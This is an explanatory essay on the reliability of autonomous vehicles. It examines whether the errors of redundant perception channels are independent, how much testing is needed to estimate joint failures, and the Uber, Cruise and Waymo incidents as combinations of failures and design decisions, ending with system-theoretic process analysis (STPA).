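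"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" deals with driving decisions and perception separately. For decisions, it proposes Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal rules on matters such as following distance and the proper response to danger. It proves that there would be no accidents if every road user obeyed the rules. But a car can obey them only if it knows what is around it, so the proof doesn't cover perception errors.

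One proposal for perception uses three subsystems based on different technologies. Each decides whether the situation is dangerous, and the car follows the majority. A subsystem can make two kinds of dangerous mistake. It can miss a real danger, or it can report one that doesn't exist (a "ghost"), which may make the car brake hard in front of another vehicle.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues don't require the subsystems to be fully independent. Their condition for mistakes A and B in two subsystems is

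P(A and B) ≤ c × P(A) × P(B)

With c = 1, the two mistakes coincide no more often than independent ones would, while with c = 100 they may coincide up to a hundred times as often. The majority is wrong only if at least two of the three subsystems are wrong, and three subsystems form three pairs. So if each subsystem produces a miss with probability at most p and a ghost with probability at most p, the car makes either mistake with probability at most 6cp².

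The table shows how reliable each subsystem must be to meet the target of one dangerous mistake per billion hours:

| c | Highest permitted error rate for each subsystem |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 77,000 hours |
| 100 | 1 in 775,000 hours |
| 10,000 | 1 in 7.7 million hours |

This is why Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that data on the order of 100,000 hours is enough to test each subsystem. The required reliability rises only with the square root of c, so even subsystems that fail together 10,000 times as often as independent ones would need less than a hundredth of the original billion hours.

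The majority rule is a compromise between the two kinds of mistake. Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond” / Amnon Shashua @ CES 2025* describes the alternative of braking whenever any of three sensors asks for it, which triples the probability of braking for no reason. With independent subsystems and p = 1 in 10,000, the two rules compare like this:

| The car brakes if | Missed danger | Ghost |
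|---|---|---|
| Any subsystem reports danger | 1 in a trillion | 3 in 10,000 |
| At least two report danger | 3 in 100 million | 3 in 100 million |

Mobileye's later documents describe two channels, one with cameras and one with radar and lidar. In many other cars, each sensor contributes part of a single picture, so the sensors complement each other but are not true backups. According to Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020), the company ran one test fleet on cameras alone and another on radar and lidar alone, to make sure that each channel could drive the car unaided. Chief executive Amnon Shashua compared this redundancy to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone and asking how likely both are to crash at once.

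Mobileye's *True Redundancy*, an undated web page, says that validating a channel takes tens of thousands of hours of data, compared with hundreds of millions for a system that merges the sensor data first. These figures fit the multiplication rule, since 10,000 × 10,000 is 100 million. Mobileye's description of its safety methodology goes further than the 2017 paper by leaving out c and giving the probability of missing a critical object as the product of the two subsystems' probabilities.

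### What the multiplication leaves out

The general rule for two events is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

Here the probability of "B given A" is the second channel's error rate when the first has already failed. Multiplying the two channels' error rates uses the second channel's error rate over all driving instead. But the second channel matters most when the first is wrong, and those moments may be unusually difficult for both.

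Suppose each channel makes a dangerous mistake in 1 of every 10,000 hours. Counting any two mistakes in the same hour as a joint failure, which is cautious if each lasts only seconds, the result depends on the second channel like this:

| Share of the first channel's failures in which the second also fails | Both fail |
|---|---|
| 0.01% (independent) | 1 in 100 million hours |
| 1% | 1 in 1 million hours |
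| 10% | 1 in 100,000 hours |
| 100% | 1 in 10,000 hours |

In the second row, the backup works in 99% of the cases where the car needs it, but the channels still fail together 100 times as often as multiplying their error rates predicts.

An analyst who drops every pair with a likelihood below 1 in 10 million would drop this one after multiplying the error rates, although its true likelihood is ten times the cut-off. If the analyst applies the rule before simulating the pair, as AutoSteve does, the effect of both channels failing will not be simulated. The pair of water-damaged wires in the lighting circuit would be dropped in the same way.

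The analyst can divide the cut-off by the first channel's error rate instead of relying on the product of the two rates. In the example, 1 in 10 million divided by 1 in 10,000 is 1 in 1,000, so the pair belongs in the analysis if the second channel fails in more than 1 in 1,000 of the cases where the first fails. The pair should stay unless there is good evidence that the rate is no higher than this.

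The factor c in the 2017 paper allows for dependence only if c stays the same as the channels improve. Suppose a single cause makes two of the three subsystems miss a danger once in 10 million hours. They will fail together at least that often, which is 100 times the target rate, however good they are otherwise. If each subsystem fails once in 77,000 hours, c is about 600. If engineers then make each subsystem ten times as reliable without removing the shared cause, c rises to about 60,000 and the car is no safer against that cause. Testing each subsystem separately for 100,000 hours would have only about a 1% chance of encountering the shared cause.

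### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Software engineers have tested the independence assumption directly. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from the same specification, and the system uses the majority's answer. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had students at two universities separately write 27 versions of a program, then ran every version on a million inputs chosen to resemble real use. The versions were very reliable, and six never failed. But two or more versions failed on the same input much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

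A group led by David Eckhardt at NASA reached the same conclusion with 20 versions of another program. The table compares the average failure rates in both experiments with the highest rate that independence would allow for a majority of three versions, which is three times the square of the average single rate:

| Failures per million inputs | Knight and Leveson | NASA |
|---|---|---|
| One version | 700 | 6,000 |
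| Majority of three, if independent | at most 1.5 | at most 108 |
| Majority of three, measured | 40 | 200 |

Redundancy therefore helped in both cases. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, using three versions made failures about 17 times rarer, but they would have been more than 470 times rarer if the versions had failed independently. In Mobileye's notation, c was about 27 for Knight and Leveson's programs and about 2 for NASA's. The more reliable programs had the higher c. This would be expected if improving programs removes separate mistakes more easily than shared ones, but two experiments are too few to establish a pattern.

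Supporters of N-version programming, led by Algirdas Avizienis at UCLA, objected that the student programs in the experiment were poor and badly tested, and that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* quotes them at length and answers that the student programs failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. It adds that the NASA programmers used a method close to the one the critics recommended, and that one of the critics, John Kelly, was in the group that analysed the NASA results.

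The critics also pointed to a UCLA experiment with six versions in six programming languages. Among the 82 faults that the developers removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical. Knight and Leveson reply that counting identical faults doesn't test independence, because different faults can cause failures on the same input. In their own experiment, faults in apparently unrelated parts of the programs did this, because certain inputs led each program into a difficult part of the problem. Their reply is convincing, and it suggests that keeping teams apart isn't enough to make their programs fail independently when all the teams have to solve the same hard cases.

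Another criticism has more force for cars. Joseph, a former student of Avizienis, argued that a system gives a wrong result only if a majority of versions make similar errors. If two versions give different wrong answers, the system can at least detect the disagreement. Knight and Leveson object that a system that produces no answer has still failed. But a car can sometimes stop safely when its channels disagree. Detecting disagreement doesn't help with missed objects, however, because two channels that miss the same pedestrian agree that the road is empty.

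These experiments don't give a value of c for a camera and a lidar. The student programs all received the same input, whereas the two sensors measure different things. Perception channels could be much less dependent than the programs were, or more dependent if engineers train them on data with the same gaps.

Language models have made this question relevant to software again. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), people have begun generating many versions of a program now that each one costs so little. Versions from one language model share its training data, so they may well share more mistakes than the 27 students' versions did. Wan and Wang's tests of models that answer questions about photographs also suggest that models share weaknesses, since the failures of three other models were a much better guide to a model's weak points than random selection.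 However, those failures came from different photographs, so the result shows that models share weaknesses to kinds of distortion but doesn't measure how likely two models are to misread the same picture.

### Why different sensors can miss the same object

Engineers generally accept that hardware parts wear out independently, which is why redundancy works so well for them. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* cautions that the same conclusion doesn't follow for design faults. The mistakes of a learned perception channel are more like design faults, because they come from its training and from what is in front of the car.

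Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues support their assumption by explaining how the sensors work. Radar copes well with bad weather but can go wrong near irrelevant metal objects, while bad weather impairs a camera but metal objects do not. Fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar, but a camera may miss an object, while a lidar may report a ghost because airborne particles reflect its light. The researchers argue that the two sensors' misses can therefore be nearly independent. They also expect a lidar in heavy fog to make the car drive slowly, so an unnecessary emergency stop would do little harm.

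This reasoning is plausible, and using different physical principles is probably the best protection. But Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues don't give a measured value of c for any pair of sensors. Their argument about fog also depends on the lidar reporting too much. If fog weakened the returning light enough for the lidar to miss a person in dark clothes, both sensors would miss that person at once.

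The choice of sensors can matter a great deal. Take again the two detectors that each miss 1 object in 100 in fog, which lasts for a thousandth of the driving time, and 1 in 100,000 otherwise. Multiplying their average rates gave 4 in 10 billion. Now compare them with a pair in which one detector has the same trouble near metal barriers instead of in fog, for just as much of the time. Assuming that the channels are independent within each condition, the true rate depends on when the bad conditions occur:

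| Bad conditions | Both miss the same object | c |
|---|---|---|
| Fog for both channels | 1 in 10 million | 250 |
| Fog for one, metal barriers for the other | 3 in 10 billion | 0.75 |

In the first car, half of each channel's misses happen in fog, when the other channel is weakest. In the second, each channel performs best when the other performs worst, so multiplying their error rates slightly overstates the risk. Testing each channel separately would give the same average error rate for all four, so it would not reveal the difference between the cars.

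Redundant channels can also fail together for reasons other than weather. In his work on nuclear plants, Brezhnev groups parts that could fail from the same cause by whether they share hardware, software, operating conditions or exposure to the environment. He reports that 450 of 3,000 failures in the plants' control systems over 564 reactor-years were multiple failures. He also describes the accident at Three Mile Island, where all three backup pumps started automatically but could not deliver any water because workers had closed valves for maintenance.

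The same grouping works for perception channels, with training added as a fifth item:

| Shared factor | Possible example |
|---|---|
| Hardware | One computer or power supply serves both channels |
| Software | Both channels use the same map or tracking program |
| Operating conditions | Both work poorly in heavy rain |
| Exposure | A passing lorry covers both sensors with mud |
| Training | Both learned from recordings of the same roads, with the same labels |

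Shared labels are an easily overlooked cause of shared errors. Engineers often train a detector on recordings in which people have labeled the objects. If those people forgot to label riders on mobility scooters, a camera detector and a lidar detector trained with the same labels could both learn to ignore such riders. If the test recordings had the same omission, these misses would not count as errors, and the test would understate both the error rate of each detector and the overlap between their errors.

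Mobileye's two channels build separate models of the road, but the company runs both models through the same driving rules, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. These rules assume a limit on how hard the car in front can brake. If an engineer set that limit too low, both models could be correct and the rules would still allow a following distance that is too short. The argument about perception errors wouldn't cover this mistake, because it concerns driving decisions, but the second channel wouldn't prevent a resulting accident either.

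### How much data a joint estimate needs

Engineers can reduce dependence between channels by using separate recordings, separate labelling teams and sensors with different physical weaknesses. Mobileye also uses different methods within a channel, as its camera subsystem detects vehicles both by recognising their appearance and by triangulating between several cameras. Triangulation could detect an unusually shaped vehicle that recognition misses, though glare might cause both methods to fail.

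Engineers can't tell from any of these measures how much dependence remains. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments can't justify the independence assumption when the required failure rates are extremely low. They also consider arguments from judgement too weak for engineers to take independence as given.

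To show with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than once in N hours, engineers need about 3N hours without one. Showing that each of two channels fails less than once in 10,000 hours therefore takes 30,000 failure-free hours. If the channels fail independently, their joint failure rate would be below once in 100 million hours. Showing that rate directly would take 300 million failure-free hours, so nearly all of the reduction in testing comes from assuming independence.

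Estimating P(B given A) separately takes as much testing as measuring the joint failure rate directly. To show that the second channel fails in less than 1% of the first one's failures, engineers need to observe about 300 failures of the first channel with no failure of the second. At one failure per 10,000 hours, that takes 3 million hours, the same time needed to show that the joint rate is below one per million hours.

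Some errors are easy to find in a recording of ordinary driving. If the camera channel reports a cyclist and the lidar channel doesn't, one of them is wrong, and an engineer can check the recording to see which. But if both miss the cyclist, they don't disagree, so engineers need other evidence of the error, such as a human driver braking for no apparent reason, or a later moment when the cyclist is closer and at least one channel detects the cyclist.

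A standard method for estimating how many objects both channels missed uses the number that only one channel detected. It assumes that the channels miss objects independently, as multiplying their error rates does, so it can't be used to check the multiplication. Suppose that both channels detect 999,800 objects, only the camera detects another 100 and only the lidar detects a further 100. The method estimates that both missed 100 × 100 / 999,800, or about 0.01 objects.

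Deliberately driving in difficult conditions is more useful. In the example where fog impaired both channels, both missed the same object in 1 of 10,000 cases in fog. Engineers would see about three such misses among 30,000 objects in fog, but would need about 30 million objects in ordinary driving to see as many. Testing this way can expose a dependence quickly when engineers already suspect the condition, but it doesn't put an upper limit on joint errors in conditions nobody has thought to test.

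A large fleet could eventually measure the joint rate. CNA's *Self-driving tech supplier Mobileye plans US robotaxi service next year* (2026) reports that Mobileye intends to start with about 100 robotaxis in 2027 and hopes to expand to about 17,000 over five years. If each drove ten hours a day without a joint failure, the evidence would take this long to collect:

| Joint failure rate to rule out | Hours needed | 100 cars | 17,000 cars |
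|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million hours | 3 million | 8 years | 18 days |
| 1 in 100 million hours | 300 million | 820 years | 5 years |
| 1 in 1 billion hours | 3 billion | 8,200 years | 48 years |

The choice of target therefore matters. The 2017 paper aimed for one fatal accident in a billion hours. *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) calls comparison with an average human driver a key benchmark so far. AEE Mobility's *New safety architecture for autonomous driving* summarises the company's newer requirement as a time between failures at least as long as that of human drivers, plus a ban on unreasonable risks. A large fleet could check a rate of one fatal accident in a million hours, the 2017 figure for human drivers, without assuming independence. But passengers would already be in the cars during the check, and a major software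 update could make the earlier hours irrelevant.

### When the calculated probability is too small to believe

Multiplying error rates makes it easy to produce impressive figures by adding channels. Four independent channels that each fail in 1 of 10,000 hours would all fail in the same hour once in 10¹⁶ hours. A million cars, each driving ten hours a day, would experience this about once in 2.7 million years.

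Vesely and colleagues use 10⁻¹⁶ as an example of the "absurd numbers" that a naive calculation can produce. Like Stamatelatos and colleagues, they take such a figure as a sign that the analyst has missed a more likely way for the system to fail. In one of their examples, a system has a one-in-a-million chance of hardware failure each month, but technicians also switch it off for a five-minute check every month, which makes it unavailable about one ten-thousandth of the time. The check contributes about 100 times as much to the system's unavailability as hardware failures do, and a second set of hardware would not help if technicians switched off both sets together.

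For perception channels, the equivalent could be a camera and a lidar both blocked by snow when the car sets off. If that happened on one trip in 100,000, it would matter far more than the product of the channels' separate error rates. An analyst who gets a figure like 10⁻¹⁶ should keep the failure combination in the analysis and look for an event that could cause all the failures in it.

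## Road accidents that needed several failures at once

Engineers can check all these methods against accident reports, which record combinations of causes that did harm. For each accident, they can ask which causes would have had a row on an FMEA worksheet and which pairs a double failure matrix would have flagged. In three cases involving self-driving cars, much of what went wrong was equipment behaving as its designers intended.

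### Six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with Uber's driving system added, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The timeline below comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

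| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian about 107 metres ahead; the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Lidar detects an "unknown object", which the system assumes is standing still |
| 4.2 | The class changes to vehicle, still assumed to be stationary |
| 3.9 | The system predicts that this "vehicle" will stay in the next lane |
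| 3.8 to 2.7 | The class switches several times between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | The class changes to bicycle |
| 1.5 | The class changes to unknown object, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 | The class changes to bicycle, fully in the car's path; the system recognises an emergency and holds back the brakes |
| 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | The system sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually |
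| 0.02 | The operator begins to steer |
| 0 | The car hits the pedestrian at 39 mph |

Each time the class changed, the system discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions, so it had no record of her moving across the road. It also couldn't predict that someone would cross away from a marked crossing unless it had consistently classified them as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

If avoiding a collision required very hard braking, the system waited one second, during which it could check for a false alarm or the operator could take over. It then braked hard only if this could still prevent the collision, not merely to reduce the force of the impact.

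Volvo's emergency braking system could detect pedestrians, but Uber had switched it off during self-driving. Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands.

### Which contributors would have had a row

| Contributor | Kind | Row on the worksheet? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong and changing class | Failure | Yes, as "wrong class" |
| Operator not watching the road | Failure | Only if the worksheet covers people |
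| Earlier positions discarded | Design decision | No |
| No expectation of people crossing elsewhere | Design decision | No |
| One-second delay in braking | Design decision | No |
| No hard braking just to soften an impact | Design decision | No |
| Volvo's braking switched off | Design decision | Only for a fault that disables it |
| Pedestrian crossing at night, away from a crossing | Condition | No |

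The one-second delay would have had no row because it worked as Uber had specified. The driving system reported no sensor or system failures on the trip, and investigators found no mechanical defects. If a faulty component had delayed the brakes by a second, "brakes respond late" would have had its own row and probably a severe rating, although the consequences for the pedestrian would have been the same.

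Some of these labels are debatable. The operator broke Uber's ban on phones, and the NTSB names her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, but it also blames the company for poor supervision. Uber rarely checked its video recordings of operators, yet it had caught 18 of them breaking the phone rule in less than a year. An analyst who wrote only "operator error" would miss a problem the company could have fixed.

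### Design decisions that turned a larger combination into a pair

Suppose an analyst had made a double failure matrix for the car as Uber tested it, including the operator and treating the design decisions as fixed. The cell for "wrong class" and "operator not watching" would have received the worst rating, because nothing else would reliably have stopped the car from hitting a pedestrian. The analyst could therefore have identified the accident in advance as a pair of failures.

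The same accident would have required more failures if Uber had kept its backups:

| Arrangement | Failures needed |
|---|---|
| Two people in the car, Volvo's braking on | Wrong class, both people miss the pedestrian, Volvo's braking fails |
| Two people in the car, Volvo's braking off | Wrong class, both people miss the pedestrian |
| One person in the car, Volvo's braking off | Wrong class, that person misses the pedestrian |

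Uber went from two people in each test car to one about five months before the crash. The second person's main job was to take notes on a laptop, so this backup was weaker than it appears in the table. But each decision to remove a backup reduced the number of failures needed for a crash by one, and a worksheet of single failures would not have shown the change.

If a backup is switched off, an analyst can assign its failure a probability of 1. If the analyst instead used the manufacturer's failure rate for the braking system, say 1 in 10,000, the combination of wrong class, inattentive operator and no emergency braking would seem 10,000 times less likely than it was.

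The operator also spent 34% of the time the vehicle was moving looking down towards where she had put her phone. An analyst who had assumed that an operator would look away 1 time in 1,000 would have underestimated the chance of both failures occurring together on this trip by a factor of 340. The two failures may not be independent either. The NTSB cites research showing that people monitor automation less well when it seldom fails, so a more reliable driving system could make its operator less attentive.

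### Which contributors were necessary

The NTSB's evidence allows a rough test of whether several of the contributors belong in a minimal cut set.

An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond and would probably have avoided the collision or reduced its force. Volvo simulated its emergency braking with 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British vehicle safety organisation, tested the same model of car with a dummy. In those tests, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably.

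Uber simulated the accident with software from September 2018. The new version recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and braked early enough to avoid her. It both kept an object's earlier positions and allowed for people crossing anywhere, so the simulation doesn't show whether either change alone would have been enough.

Removing the one-second delay would probably not have prevented the collision. Uber had also set a limit of 5 metres per second cubed on how quickly the braking force could build up. If the car had started braking within this limit as soon as it recognised the emergency, it would still have hit the pedestrian at roughly 35 mph. After the crash, Uber raised the limit to 20. With the higher limit and no delay, the impact speed would have been roughly 23 mph. Raising the limit but keeping the delay would have made almost no difference. These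 estimates use the speeds in the NTSB's timeline and ignore any lag in the brakes. They suggest that design decisions can combine in the same way as failures.

### A pull-over manoeuvre in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a car in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her in front of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi hit her at 18.6 mph, according to Smart Cities Dive. It stopped, then set off again with her trapped underneath, according to Luu's notes on the legal review of the case. It dragged her about 6 metres at up to 7.7 mph while pulling over. She survived with serious injuries.

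In Tempe, the system never recognised the pedestrian. Cruise's taxi had correctly detected, classified and tracked the woman before the first car hit her, according to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*, which summarises a technical review by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The important mistakes came afterwards. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three from the same review: the taxi failed to detect where the woman was, and misjudged both which part of it had hit her and its own position. As a result, it kept driving instead of making an emergency stop.

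Pulling over is a sensible response to a minor bump because it gets the car out of traffic. An FMEA could include "pulls over when it should stay still" as a failure mode, but its severity would depend on whether anyone was under the car. An analyst who assumes that everything else is normal would rate the severity as if nobody were there.

A matrix would be more useful if it paired "loses track of a person after a collision" with "misjudges the point of impact". A taxi that detected someone underneath it would presumably stay still even if it misjudged the point of impact. One that correctly detected a head-on collision with a person might stay still even if it then lost track of them. But multiplying the two error rates would be unsafe, because a person lying against the car could be hard for its sensors to locate, which could cause both errors.

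The evidence for this case is less independent than the evidence for Tempe. Cruise hired Exponent and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review the events. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients include Cruise and General Motors. Koopman (2024) analyses the accident from a safety engineer's perspective but relies mainly on the same two reviews, and the published version of Exponent's technical review is redacted.

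### One power cut and hundreds of cars

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where cars take turns, but they sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But they sent so many requests that a backlog formed, and taxis waiting for an answer added to the congestion.

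In a filing to the state regulator, Waymo (2026) reports that 829 of its vehicles were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Requests rose well above normal at about 5 pm, and the company suspended its service at about 5:55.

An invented example shows how much a shared condition matters. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo has about 70 remote assistants. Suppose all 70 are on duty and serve only these 829 taxis. If each taxi needs help 1% of the time, independently of the others, about eight need it at any moment, and the chance that more than 70 do is less than 1 in 10^40. If a power cut raises the share to 10%, about 83 taxis need help at once and the queue grows. The calculation for independent requests works for an ordinary day but not for a power cut, because the requests then have a common cause.

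The city's records fit Waymo's account of the evening. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) counts 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most came between 6 and 8 pm, after the rise in requests. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. A stalled taxi delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes.

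The backlog was only part of the problem. Firefighters who reached the substation at 2:20 pm found a Waymo taxi in the way, more than two hours before the rise in requests. Waymo says some of the 1,593 stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic. It began recalling cars at about 3 pm because its facilities had lost power, so the same event affected both the taxis and the places they needed to return to. SFMTA says dispatchers had already struggled to get an effective response from the hotline during an emergency in June 2025.

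Outsiders can't tell from the published data how many stops the backlog caused, though the shared-cause explanation probably accounts for much of the evening's trouble. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo at first treated the number of stops as a trade secret. Waymo has since released the total, but SFMTA still lacks the duration and location of each stop.

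An FMEA for one taxi might contain the rows "traffic signal dark" and "remote help slow", both with mild effects. Pairing them in a matrix would give a taxi stuck at a junction, which is a nuisance. The emergency arose because hundreds of taxis faced the same pair of failures at once, and a matrix for one vehicle has no cell for that. Stanford CIS, a law school research centre, adds that some stranded taxis blocked others, and suggests that treating each vehicle as independent may make such a jam harder to clear.

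The stoppages could happen without any fault in the taxis. Fortune (2025) quotes the safety researcher Philip Koopman, who attributes them to how Waymo managed its operations, apparently not to a software failure in the cars. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests and a way to tell its taxis that an area has lost power. According to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), the company also says it can increase remote help to meet demand. The alert could help it do so sooner, but it would still need enough trained people for a larger fleet.

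### What was foreseeable

Investigators know which combination mattered after an accident, but beforehand it is one of very many. If Uber's engineers had listed 100 failures, design decisions and conditions, they could have formed about 1.2 billion combinations of six. Even the small invented perception system has almost 1.8 million cells when its error pairs are combined with the operating conditions.

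Uber delayed hard braking because it feared false alarms, and it is also easy to overlook in hindsight why this seemed reasonable. Its test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB doesn't attribute those crashes to false alarms, but they show why unnecessary braking would have been a concern. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the delay, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph, compared with 45 mph before the crash, so the result doesn't show whether the delay had been useful at higher speeds.

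But Uber could have examined the pair "system misjudges a person crossing" and "operator not watching" without searching 1.2 billion combinations or predicting the bicycle, the darkness or the exact sequence of classes. Its training course used motorised dummies to prepare operators for people crossing the road unexpectedly, and operators said they often met such people on test drives. The company also knew that some operators used their phones. On an earlier lap, the same operator had looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road without anyone being hurt, but nobody reviewed the recording before the crash.

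The first part of the Cruise accident would have been harder to predict, since it required another driver to throw a person into the taxi's path. But engineers could have asked what the taxi would do if someone were underneath it, however they got there. Power cuts were even easier to foresee. Waymo says its confirmation procedure had worked in smaller outages, but those didn't test whether its staff could cope with hundreds of taxis at once.

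### Looking for unsafe control instead of failures

In each of these cases, a car did something that would have been right in another situation. Waiting before braking is right if the alarm is false, pulling over is right after a minor bump, and asking for help is right if somebody answers promptly. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method for finding this kind of problem. Nancy Leveson developed it on the principle that accidents can result from unsafe interactions even when no component has failed.

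The analyst first names the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, then draws a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. For every control action, the analyst asks four questions. For braking in the Uber car, they could lead to these answers:

| When is the action unsafe? | Example |
|---|---|
| When the controller doesn't give it | The car doesn't brake for a person in its path |
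| When the controller gives it | The car brakes hard for a false alarm with another vehicle close behind |
| When it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The car waits a second before braking |
| When it stops too soon or lasts too long | The car releases the brakes before the person is clear |

The analyst then looks for why each could happen, including faults, design decisions and wrong beliefs about the surroundings. The discarded positions, the delay and the disabled Volvo system would all belong in this analysis, whether or not anything was broken. For Cruise, the pull-over would be an action that is unsafe when a person is under the taxi. For Waymo, permission to proceed would be an action that comes too late. But an analyst who drew only one taxi and one remote assistant might still miss the queue.

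Leveson and John Thomas claim in their *STPA Handbook* (2018) that, in comparisons, STPA found all the causes that FMEA and other traditional methods found and many more, often involving software or no failure at all. But *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA Safety Analysis Methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2019) reported similar results from FMEA and STPA on the same collision avoidance system. Some of the same researchers had done the STPA for an earlier study, which may have helped them with the FMEA. Similar lists of hazards also don't show which method is better at finding combinations like the one in Tempe.

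STPA doesn't require the analyst to go through every pair of failures, but whether an action is unsafe depends on the situation. Ten control actions lead to only 40 questions. Asking each of them in all 4,096 settings of the invented perception system would mean answering 163,840 questions. At five minutes each, that is nearly seven years of work, so the analyst still has to decide which settings to leave out.
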